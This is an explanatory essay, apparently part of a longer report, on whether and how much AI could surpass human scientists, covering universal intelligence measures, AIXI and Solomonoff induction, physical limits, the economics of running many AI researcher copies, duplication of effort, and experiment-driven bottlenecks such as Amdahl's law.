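Still, it is hard to separate the effects of more hardware from those of better principles in the evolution of the brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cell, but biologists don't know how much of the difference between the two species comes from size and how much from new wiring. If most of it comes from size, then more hardware alone once produced language and science, and might produce something comparable again. If it comes mainly from new wiring, a better mechanism evolved in a few million years, and there may be others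 to find.

### A scale for all possible minds

To say how much room there is above humans, one needs a scale that doesn't depend on humans. An IQ score won't do, since it only compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the formula behind the Legg-Hutter score, which measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments:

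Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
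| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to earn in μ, between 0 and 1 |
| Σ | The instruction to add up the results for all environments |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of π |

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

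The measure gives higher scores to programs that can handle a wider range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any setting. A program that also remembers the previous step does better still, and one that plans ahead does better again. For instance, the planning program might give up a small reward now to climb a slide and get a bigger one on the way down. These programs differ in how they learn and choose, not in how many facts they start with, and this difference is close to what Wang means by mechanism.

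The measure shows that mechanisms can differ greatly in quality, at least among very simple agents, but it doesn't establish where humans are on the scale. Legg and Hutter think people would do well in very simple environments but can't say how they would do in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

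### The top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described before he and Legg devised the measure, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it lowers the weight of the environments in which that observation was unlikely. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and results, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

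AIXI is the best agent on average, but other agents may do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter give the example of a stranger who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes earns the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive, but would do worse in most other games.

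AIXI makes its predictions by Solomonoff induction. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a limit on this method's total error when it predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones that some program of k bits can produce. Before each bit, the method gives some probability to the wrong value. The sum of these probabilities over the whole sequence is at most k × ln 2 plus a constant, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

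If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the total error is at most about 693 plus the constant. The method makes a mistake when it gives the wrong value a probability of more than a half, so ignoring the constant, it makes fewer than 1,400 mistakes in an endless sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar limit on the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities when the data involve chance.

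An ideal learner would therefore need few observations to discover a simple law, because the number of errors it makes depends on how complicated the law is, not on how much data there is. An AI that came closer to this ideal than people do could learn more from each experiment, but nobody has measured how close human scientists already are.

The guarantee is also weaker for the kind of data scientists usually have. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. If the shortest program that produces the data is as long as the data, there is no guarantee of doing better than chance. Real data often mix a simple pattern with much unpredictable detail. For example, every second bit in a sequence might repeat the one before, while the others follow no rule. The method learns to predict the repeated bits, with errors that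 shrink towards zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns of this kind, the errors shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. A scientist looking for one regularity among unpredictable details might therefore need much more data than the simple guarantee suggests.

### How far away and how steep

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Even if one could, considering every possible future would take far too long. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that turning the score into a practical test is not straightforward, for similar reasons. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, but the agent in their proof looks up AIXI's first moves in a stored table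 that nobody knows how to fill in.

Wang has another reason to discount AIXI, since he defines intelligence by how a system copes with scarce resources and AIXI has unlimited computing power. The existence of a perfect learner with infinite time doesn't show that any mechanism could use a fixed amount of time much better than people do.

Leike and Hutter also show that the score depends heavily on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs describing environments. A description can be short on one machine and long on another. Changing the machine changes the number of errors in Solomonoff's predictions by at most a constant, because one machine can imitate another with a program of fixed length. The choice of machine can matter much more for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which one of the simplest environments requires the agent to follow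 a certain routine and never rewards it again if it departs from that routine. An AIXI built on this machine follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, so it never learns whether departing would really end its rewards. Its score on an ordinary machine can be close to the lowest possible. On a suitably chosen machine, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

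These machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already warned that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. However, there is no agreed definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter describe a failed attempt to find one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and without that appeal there is no obvious reason to give simple environments more weight. The score is therefore more useful for thinking about general ability than for proving that a particular mind is the best possible.

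Even if everyone agreed on the scale and that its top is far away, we still wouldn't know how hard it is to move up. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. By their cautious estimate, effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step up the scale took ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI would move up one step a year. That would be steady progress rather than an explosion, and it would end when effective compute stopped growing. A better algorithm could make progress much easier, but the theory of AIXI doesn't provide one.

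*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much extra error a predictor can make if it falls slightly short of Solomonoff's. The extra error is small when averaged over all environments, with simple ones weighted more heavily. But in a single environment it can, in the worst case, double with each additional bit of complexity. A shortfall of a thousandth of a bit could then cause an error on the order of a million in an environment that takes 30 bits to describe.

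Frontier research may be closer to this bad case than everyday work is, because it involves patterns that are rare in the training data. But Li and Teng construct the worst case by deliberately making a predictor worse where errors do the most damage, so they aren't forecasting how real systems will fail. They also find a partial remedy. If developers ensure that the tasks they care about are at most C times rarer in training than in use, the damage grows roughly in proportion to C. This gives developers a reason to create extra training data for rare but important kinds of problem.

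### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any ASI, several of them from physics. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, matter can compute only so fast, and a given space can hold only so much information. Some experiments also have to run in real time, because nobody can simulate a living body or an economy precisely enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible. No instrument measures with perfect precision, which limits what anyone can predict or control.

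The remaining limits come from mathematics. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Other problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route through a large number of towns, can be solved in principle but seem to take impossibly long in the worst case.

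Humans face all these limits too, so they are no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. Light travels about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, so the limit on signal speed, at least, leaves plenty of room for improvement. The mathematical limits are often less restrictive than they sound, because a good approximation is usually enough. For example, delivery companies don't need the shortest possible route, and their software quickly finds one that is nearly as short.

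We also can't tell from the list whether an ASI could cure ageing. Repairing an old body would break no known law of physics, but a treatment may still be infeasible. The answer depends on details such as how many kinds of damage there are, whether doctors can detect them in living tissue, and whether repairing one makes another worse. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about restoring biodiversity to its pre-industrial level. A species with frozen tissue in a museum might be recoverable, but exact restoration might be impossible for one whose DNA has completely disappeared, because the necessary information is missing.

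In his blog post *Superintelligence*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, is confident that people can build machines smarter than they are but much less sure that those machines could be vastly smarter. He argues that the brain is a machine and that AI can do without some of its biases, such as the wish for status or the habit of accepting a group's beliefs. AI can also have more data and memory. But many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and he says nobody has yet discovered the limits of intelligence. The post is undated, but it replies to a newspaper article of 23 January 2022, so it probably dates from early that year and doesn't take account of the systems built since.

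Exponential difficulty does limit what brute force can do. If the lock in the earlier example gave no clicks, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. If most scientific problems were like that, even enormous increases in computing power would make AI only slightly better at research. But many scientific problems have structure that a good researcher can exploit, and neither Bengio nor anyone else knows how much of it is still undiscovered. His caution about *vastly* smarter machines is reasonable, but it is compatible with AI having a large practical advantage, because the first part of his argument already allows for better reasoning and more memory.

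### Differences among scientists

Chalmers says that a relatively small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. If small differences among humans matter this much, a machine only slightly better than the best human might achieve far more.

Publication records show large differences in output between researchers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred people with one paper, there was about one with ten. William Shockley studied research laboratories in the 1950s and also found very unequal output among people working in the same place.

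Shockley's explanation was that a scientist has to succeed at several things in turn, including finding a good problem, solving it, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. If the effects multiply, someone who is 50% better at each of eight steps will produce about 26 times as much. This supports one part of Chalmers's argument, because it shows how modest advantages could combine into a large lead. It also means that a scientist can be very productive without an extraordinary mind.

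The number of papers someone publishes is a poor measure of ability, however. The head of a large laboratory may be listed as an author on dozens of papers a year that others wrote, and early success brings money and collaborators that lead to more success. We also can't tell from someone's achievements what would have happened without them. In 1936, Turing and Alonzo Church published different solutions to the mathematical problem that led Turing to devise his machine, so the theory of computation would probably have developed without Turing, though perhaps more slowly.

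Wang would call most of these differences skill, because he thinks people share the same basic mechanism and differ mainly in what they have learned. A great chemist can't do great work in history without years of study, which supports his view. But by his own standard, the important question is whether the best scientists also learn a new field faster than others, and publication counts don't measure that.

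Who is right may not matter much for Kruel's question. Parity means matching a competent researcher, and the best researchers are already much better than that. If skill explains their lead, an AI could acquire the same skill and become substantially better than a competent researcher without any new mechanism. It is harder to infer how far AI could surpass the best people, because nobody has observed a scientist with more than human ability.

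## The view that speed, copies and shared knowledge are enough

AI could surpass human scientists even if no single system ever thought better than a competent scientist. Computers have already done research that people could do in principle but not in practice. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* gives the example of the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In the 1970s mathematicians worked out how to prove it by checking a very large number of cases, which they had a computer do. A person could have followed any one step, but there were far too many to work through by hand.

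People who think speed, copies and shared knowledge are enough expect something similar across research once AI systems can do all of it at a human level. This requires the work of many competent systems to accumulate.

### What digital researchers can do that people can't

Each of the six digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list could change how research is done. One is the speed at which a system takes in and produces information. Current language models can take in several books within seconds, while a chemist who reads five papers a day gets through about 1,800 a year. An AI chemist could therefore check before every experiment whether anyone had already tried it, provided the results were available digitally.

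The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people can pass on so little information at a time that they have to compress what they know into concepts. He suspects that machines without this limit may not form concepts as deep as people do. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems many human concepts anyway, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

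Faster processing shortens the time spent thinking between experiments. If analyzing an experiment takes a person two months but takes an AI one night, the next experiment can start the following morning.

A larger working memory would let one system consider a whole project at once, including every laboratory notebook and line of code. In a human team, each member knows only part of the project, and mistakes often arise where one person's work depends on another's. Current models have only part of this advantage, because they still have trouble with tasks that involve very long inputs.

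AI systems can also move from one computer to another. A system could move to a larger machine for a hard calculation, or to a hospital's own computers if the patient records can't leave the building. It could also run a forty-year study of ageing from start to finish, while a human scientist might retire partway through.

An AI specialist can be copied exactly, and each copy starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a university needs years to train one more human specialist. Genewein and colleagues think a research group could have twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. A group could also try two approaches to a problem with researchers of identical background, which would make the comparison much fairer.

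The last advantage is that AI systems could share more of their experience. Scientists learn from each other mainly through papers, which leave out most of what went wrong. AI systems could exchange complete records of their work, and identical copies could also pool the numerical changes that training makes to their networks. If one copy discovered that a batch of chemicals was contaminated, all the others could stop using it the same day. However, a record of what someone did doesn't always show why they did it. For example, a log might show that a skilled operator lowered the heat at a certain moment, but not the smell that prompted it.

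Fast communication could also make large groups easier to run. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000, so large organisations rely on layers of managers who pass on summaries. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every member of the organisation directly.

### How many researchers a budget buys

To estimate how many AI researchers there might be, Genewein and colleagues start from three trends of the past decade. Each year, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have let each unit of computing power do about 3 times as much. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 for their estimate of yearly growth in effective compute.

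The factor of 2.5 is growth in spending, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory with a fixed budget. The number of AI researchers such a laboratory can afford grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year. The table assumes that it can afford 1,000 at parity.

| Years after parity | Fixed budget | Budget that grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4,500 | 11,250 |
| 3 | About 91,000 | About 1.4 million |
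| 5 | About 1.8 million | About 180 million |

In the last column, the laboratory would be spending almost 100 times as much by the fifth year as at the start. But even on a fixed budget, it could soon match the 100,000 person-years of work in the DeepMind group's test for ASI. A person works perhaps 1,800 hours a year and a computer can run for all 8,760, so about 20,000 copies thinking at human speed could work the same number of hours in one year. The laboratory in the table would have that many copies after two years. It might still fail the test, because the copies could work as many hours as people without achieving as much.

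The calculation also assumes that all three trends continue after parity. It assumes that the laboratory spends every gain on more copies of the same system, when it might prefer fewer but better ones. It also assumes that the laboratory keeps using the same share of its computing power to run researchers, although those researchers will want some of it for experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, which would reduce the number of copies.

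On the other hand, a factor of 4.5 may be too low. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, depending on the study and the tests used. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers, so it overstates the fall in the underlying cost. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost falls by a factor of 4 each year, which would still turn 1,000 researchers into about a million in five years.

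### Estimates of research effort after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar estimate for the whole world. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. They place parity at the point where all AI systems together contribute as much as all human researchers together. This milestone differs from one system matching one researcher, and it depends on how many systems are running.

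MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort already grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by 2.5 for growth in the computing power available to run models. The DeepMind group's estimate is 11-fold, mostly because it puts the efficiency gain at only threefold. As evidence for the higher figure, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a model with a better score on one general-knowledge test cost about $0.04. This 500-fold fall in price may not reflect an equal gain in efficiency, and a small model that does well on one test may be worse at other work.

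They give two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and AI systems improve their own software, so effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

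MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress, at recent rates, into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. This allows for duplicated work and for discoveries getting harder to make. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows by much more than that, enough to produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. That calculation treats research as pure thinking. They accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

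These figures are so large that the forecast could hold even if the growth rates are far off. If effort grew only twofold a year instead of fivefold, it would still increase about 1,000-fold in ten years. The forecast is more sensitive to how much each additional researcher contributes when there are already millions.

### Noah Smith's case

The economist Noah Smith agrees that numbers matter, but also thinks AI can do things that human researchers can't do even in groups. His blog post *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith 2026, Noahpinion, 29 October) begins with the supply of researchers. A country can send more people to graduate school, but the most able tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows, which doesn't happen with copies of an AI system. He cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who found that the profession's growth had lowered the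 average ability of American researchers by between 37% and 53%.

Smith also says that AI removes much of the "burden of knowledge", the years a scientist spends learning what others have already found. People may be past their most original years by the time they reach the frontier of a field. An AI can reach it quickly, change fields more easily, and combine methods from several subjects even if no one person has studied them all.

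One of his examples is a project in which OpenAI divided the analysis of a mouse-brain dataset among thousands of AI agents. The dataset records how disrupting individual genes affects different types of brain cell. Each agent took one disrupted gene, studied how the cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. The team then combined the agents' reports. The agents reproduced findings from earlier human analyses and came up with new leads. OpenAI's researchers estimated that people going through the genes one at a time would have needed months to a year.

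This example shows that AI makes it practical to put a thousand workers on a job for which nobody would hire a thousand biologists. The job was easy to divide because each gene could be analysed separately, so a thousand biologists could also have done it by sharing out the genes. The agents' explanations are still hypotheses, and OpenAI says they need further experiments.

Smith argues that many agents can work on many different problems at once, even if they can't solve any one problem much faster. He accepts that people may still have to do some of the long-term conceptual thinking, but he thinks this probably won't last.

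According to Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, Smith has compared AI to the ship's computer and the android Data in *Star Trek*. Both have roughly human taste, judgement and intuition, but are far better than people at mathematics and scientific models. He thinks it makes sense for AI to differ from humans mainly in things like memory and computing speed, since people may already be as good as anything can be in some other areas. His optimism about science therefore doesn't depend on AI having better judgement or intuition than people.

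Elsewhere on Noahpinion, Smith writes that AGI or even ASI, loosely defined, has arrived but the world "remains much the same". A great deal of machine intelligence evidently doesn't transform the world at once, though large effects may take time.

### Duplication of effort

The main objection to relying on large numbers of researchers is that those working at the same time often repeat each other's work. Suppose 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising experiments at random. On average, they will carry out only about 63 different experiments. Identical copies of an AI might do worse, because they may all choose the same experiment if they rank the experiments in the same order.

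Economists often model this loss by making the rate of progress proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort, measured here as the number of equally good researchers, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and 10,000 copies make progress 10,000 times as fast as one. They are 1,000 times as fast if λ is 0.75, and only 100 times as fast if λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers.

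Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, at which 100 times the effort gives about 30 times the progress. They mention some evidence that λ is above 0.5, but λ is hard to measure because a field that is running out of easy discoveries also gets less from each additional researcher. They also use Ekerdt and Wu's work to argue that λ is probably closer to 1 for AI. About half of what looks like duplication in the historical data may instead be a fall in average ability as more people become researchers, which wouldn't happen with copies of an AI system.

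AI systems could also reduce genuine duplication. In the example of the 100 experiments, if each researcher signed up for a different experiment on a shared list, they would carry out all 100 instead of 63. Scientists rarely have such a list, partly because they compete for credit and partly because they don't publish most of their failures. Copies that belong to one organisation would have less reason to hide their results. Some repetition is still useful, because a second laboratory may catch the first one's mistake.

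A shared list of experiments doesn't help the 101st researcher, who has no experiment left to do. This is a problem for the formula, which assumes that λ is the same for any number of researchers. By one estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, the effective number of researchers has grown only about twentyfold since 1930, so history provides little evidence about what a ten-million-fold increase would do.

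MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this problem in a note, crediting the economist Phil Trammell. As the number of researchers grows, they may use up the work that can be done in parallel, leaving almost nothing for newcomers. In one model of this, the pace of progress grows with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace. If we ignore the growing difficulty of discoveries, ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. With λ fixed at 0.75, the same increase would make it about 178,000 times as fast. We can't tell from today's data which model is more accurate, because both predict the same response to a small increase in researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under the logarithmic model, their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

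### Why speed and numbers differ

A researcher who thinks 100 times faster can do more than 100 researchers at ordinary speed when one step depends on the result of another. If a proof takes one person 100 weeks and each week's work builds on the week before, the fast researcher finishes it in one week. The 100 ordinary researchers still need close to 100 weeks, because 99 of them have nothing to work on until the current step is done.

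Most projects combine work that has to be done in order with work that can be divided. If 20 weeks of a 100-week project have to be done in order and the other 80 can be divided freely, a hundred researchers need 20 + 80/100 = 20.8 weeks, while one researcher working 100 times as fast needs one week. If all the work can be divided, both take a week. For pure thinking, then, a researcher who is 100 times as fast is at least as useful as a hundred researchers, and avoids duplication by knowing what it has already tried. At that speed, a forty-year human career would take about five months.

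In the formula, if λ is 0.5, replacing one researcher with 100 makes progress ten times as fast. But speeding up a whole research community 100 times, including its tools and experiments, makes progress 100 times as fast whatever λ is, because the same things happen in a hundredth of the time. The gain is smaller if only the thinking speeds up.

But speed is harder to increase than the number of copies. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies, but they don't usually make one copy think twice as fast, because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. Chips working together on one model also lose time passing data to each other. More computing power can also let a model think for longer about a single problem, but Genewein and colleagues say that with today's models the benefit levels off fairly soon. A laboratory with a large budget may therefore have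 many AI researchers that are only somewhat faster than people.

### Whether many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one

A further objection is that a large amount of ordinary work may never add up to exceptional work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard models of research add up everyone's productivity into a single total. If Radford is 1,000 times as productive as a first-year computer science student, these models treat 1,000 students as equal to him. Whatever the real ratio is, the models imply that some number of students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible. First-year students don't know which ideas are worth trying, and adding more students wouldn't supply that knowledge.

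A chess match that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe supports Tadepalli's intuition. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, won a single game against a team of tens of thousands of people. Four very strong players suggested moves, and the team analysed them and voted. However, voting is a poor way to pool chess analysis, because a person who has seen the winning move still has only one vote. A team that could check each suggestion and keep the best might have done better.

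One reply to Tadepalli is that AI systems at parity would match competent researchers, not first-year students, even at choosing what to try. His own model allows for this. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them. He assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task that AI can do, which he finds much easier to accept than assuming it for research as a whole. His objection is therefore strongest before parity, while there are still tasks that no number of copies can do.

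It doesn't disappear at parity, because Radford is also much better than a competent researcher. If his advantage is that he finds good ideas more often, then a thousand competent researchers will find as many between them, provided they can recognise the good ones. If he has ideas that competent researchers would never have, adding more competent researchers won't help. Most exceptional scientists probably have some of both advantages, and it is hard to distinguish the two using their published work.

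Copying makes the gap easier to close for AI than for people. No company can hire a second Radford, but if developers managed to build one AI system as good as he is, every copy would be just as good.

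## The view that experiments and data set the pace

People who think experiments and data set the pace of research can accept that AI may think better or faster than people, or run in enormous numbers. They argue that discoveries require experiments and data as well as thinking, and that these will hold research back once thinking is plentiful. In a study of aging, for example, even a thousand copies of the best biologist alive would have to wait for the mice to grow old.

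### Why thinking isn't enough

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that no mind, however powerful, could figure out how the human body works just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Experiments produce contradictory results that call for more experiments, and each experiment on living things takes days, months or years. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly thinks building more intelligent AI also takes trial and error.

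He doesn't expect simulations to remove the problem. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone still has to check it against the real thing, which moves at its own pace. By his reasoning, a simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body.

A field's need for experiments depends on what its simulations can safely leave out. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Sun and Moon except how they move. Nobody knows which details of a living cell can be ignored in the same way, so simulations are less likely to replace experiments in biology.

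Kelly's remark about physicists is too strong, because existing data often contain more than people have noticed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used known irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an undiscovered planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position on the first night they looked. They still needed a telescope, but his calculation saved them a search of the whole sky. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and mainly denies that the results would be instant.

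Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, makes a similar argument from history. His September 2026 Bloomberg column, *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, disputes the assumption that enough intelligence can solve any problem. One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which brought many of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for just 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone.

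These figures show that building the bomb required far more than physicists. But they measure shares of the cost, not the time, so we can't use them to estimate how much sooner better physicists would have finished it. Better ideas might also have made the plants smaller. For example, the project gave up on gas centrifuges, which later enriched uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that its gaseous diffusion plant needed. However, engineers needed years of further testing to make centrifuges work well, which supports Mukunda's point.

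### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, thinks two views are equally implausible, that superior intelligence would solve everything within days and that it would add very little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics to explain why. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and research may likewise gain little from more intelligence if something else is scarce. He lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves.

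| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments build on the result of an earlier one |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, very far ahead |
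| Constraints from people | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | A chip becomes unreliable if it has too many transistors per square centimetre |

Small errors multiply in chaotic systems, which severely limits how far ahead anyone can predict them. Suppose the error in a forecast grows tenfold every four days. Making the starting measurements 1,000 times more precise then extends the forecast by only twelve days, however intelligent the forecaster is.

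Some other limits are less fixed than they look. A comment in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, suggests that human-like robots could run physical experiments at least ten times as fast as people. Robots might be that much faster at moving liquids between tubes, which takes a technician hours, but they would still have to wait days for the cells to grow.

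Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time. AI might design a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator. Mukunda's column includes a human example. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac because his designs didn't work at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda uses the story to show the value of feedback, but it also shows that inventive people can get feedback sooner, since testing a small wing in a tunnel is much quicker than building and flying a glider.

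### How much faster thinking helps

A project that takes 100 weeks might consist of 50 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the thinking takes half a week but the waiting still takes 50, so the project takes 50.5 weeks. That is 100/50.5 = 1.98 times faster, and even instant thinking would only make the project twice as fast.

If w is the share of time spent waiting and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

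1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl originally applied to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

The table's figures are for researchers who run the same experiments as before. If better judgement let them skip half of the waiting in the 100-week project, the project would take 25.5 weeks, which is 3.9 times faster. So once thinking is fast, choosing experiments well speeds up research much more than thinking even faster does.

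In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones builds a more general model around Amodei's question. He treats research as a large set of tasks and examines how much progress a fixed budget buys. This depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly slow tasks hold back the rest. Small improvements in the machines speed up progress in proportion to their share of the budget. For example, if 30% of a research budget goes to machines and they become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by about 0.3%.

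For very large improvements, the strength of the bottlenecks matters most. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and is at first no more cost-effective at them than people, but then improves until those tasks cost almost nothing. The laboratory can move all its money to the other half and do twice as much there. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, progress doubles, as in the 100-week project. But extra work on the cheap tasks can sometimes make up for a shortage of other work, as when better analysis gets more out of each experiment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when one input can't replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, Jones's formula gives a fourfold speed-up instead of a doubling. The speed-up still has a firm limit, but that limit depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

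### How few experiments could be enough

Good judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for something, exactly one is right, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or no answer. A researcher who tests the explanations one at a time will need about 512 experiments on average, which will take about 43 years.

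A better plan is to design each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predict a yes and half predict a no. The first result leaves 512 explanations, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The work takes ten months instead of 43 years, without faster thinking or better equipment.

Any researcher, however intelligent, would need at least ten yes-or-no results to tell 1,024 explanations apart, because nine results can form only 2⁹ = 512 different patterns.

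Unreliable experiments raise the minimum. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, showed how to calculate what an unreliable answer is worth. An error-free result that is equally likely to be yes or no provides one bit of information. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, it provides at most

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

Picking one explanation out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information. At 0.53 bits per experiment, a researcher who wants to be nearly certain needs at least 10/0.53, or about 19, experiments on average, and more for greater certainty.

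How much an AI could gain from better experimental design therefore depends on how many unnecessary experiments human researchers run. It could need about a fiftieth as many experiments as researchers who test one explanation at a time, but only two fewer than researchers who already manage with 12.

However, the minimum is ten only if all the explanations are equally likely at the start. If an AI could use published results to rule out all but 32 of them, five experiments would be enough. Thinking can replace some experiments in this way, as it did for Le Verrier. Better instruments can also reduce the number of experiments needed. An experiment with 32 equally likely outcomes provides five bits, so two such experiments could replace ten yes-or-no tests. A modern DNA sequencer reads billions of letters in one run, which helps to explain why new measuring tools have had such a large effect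 on biology.

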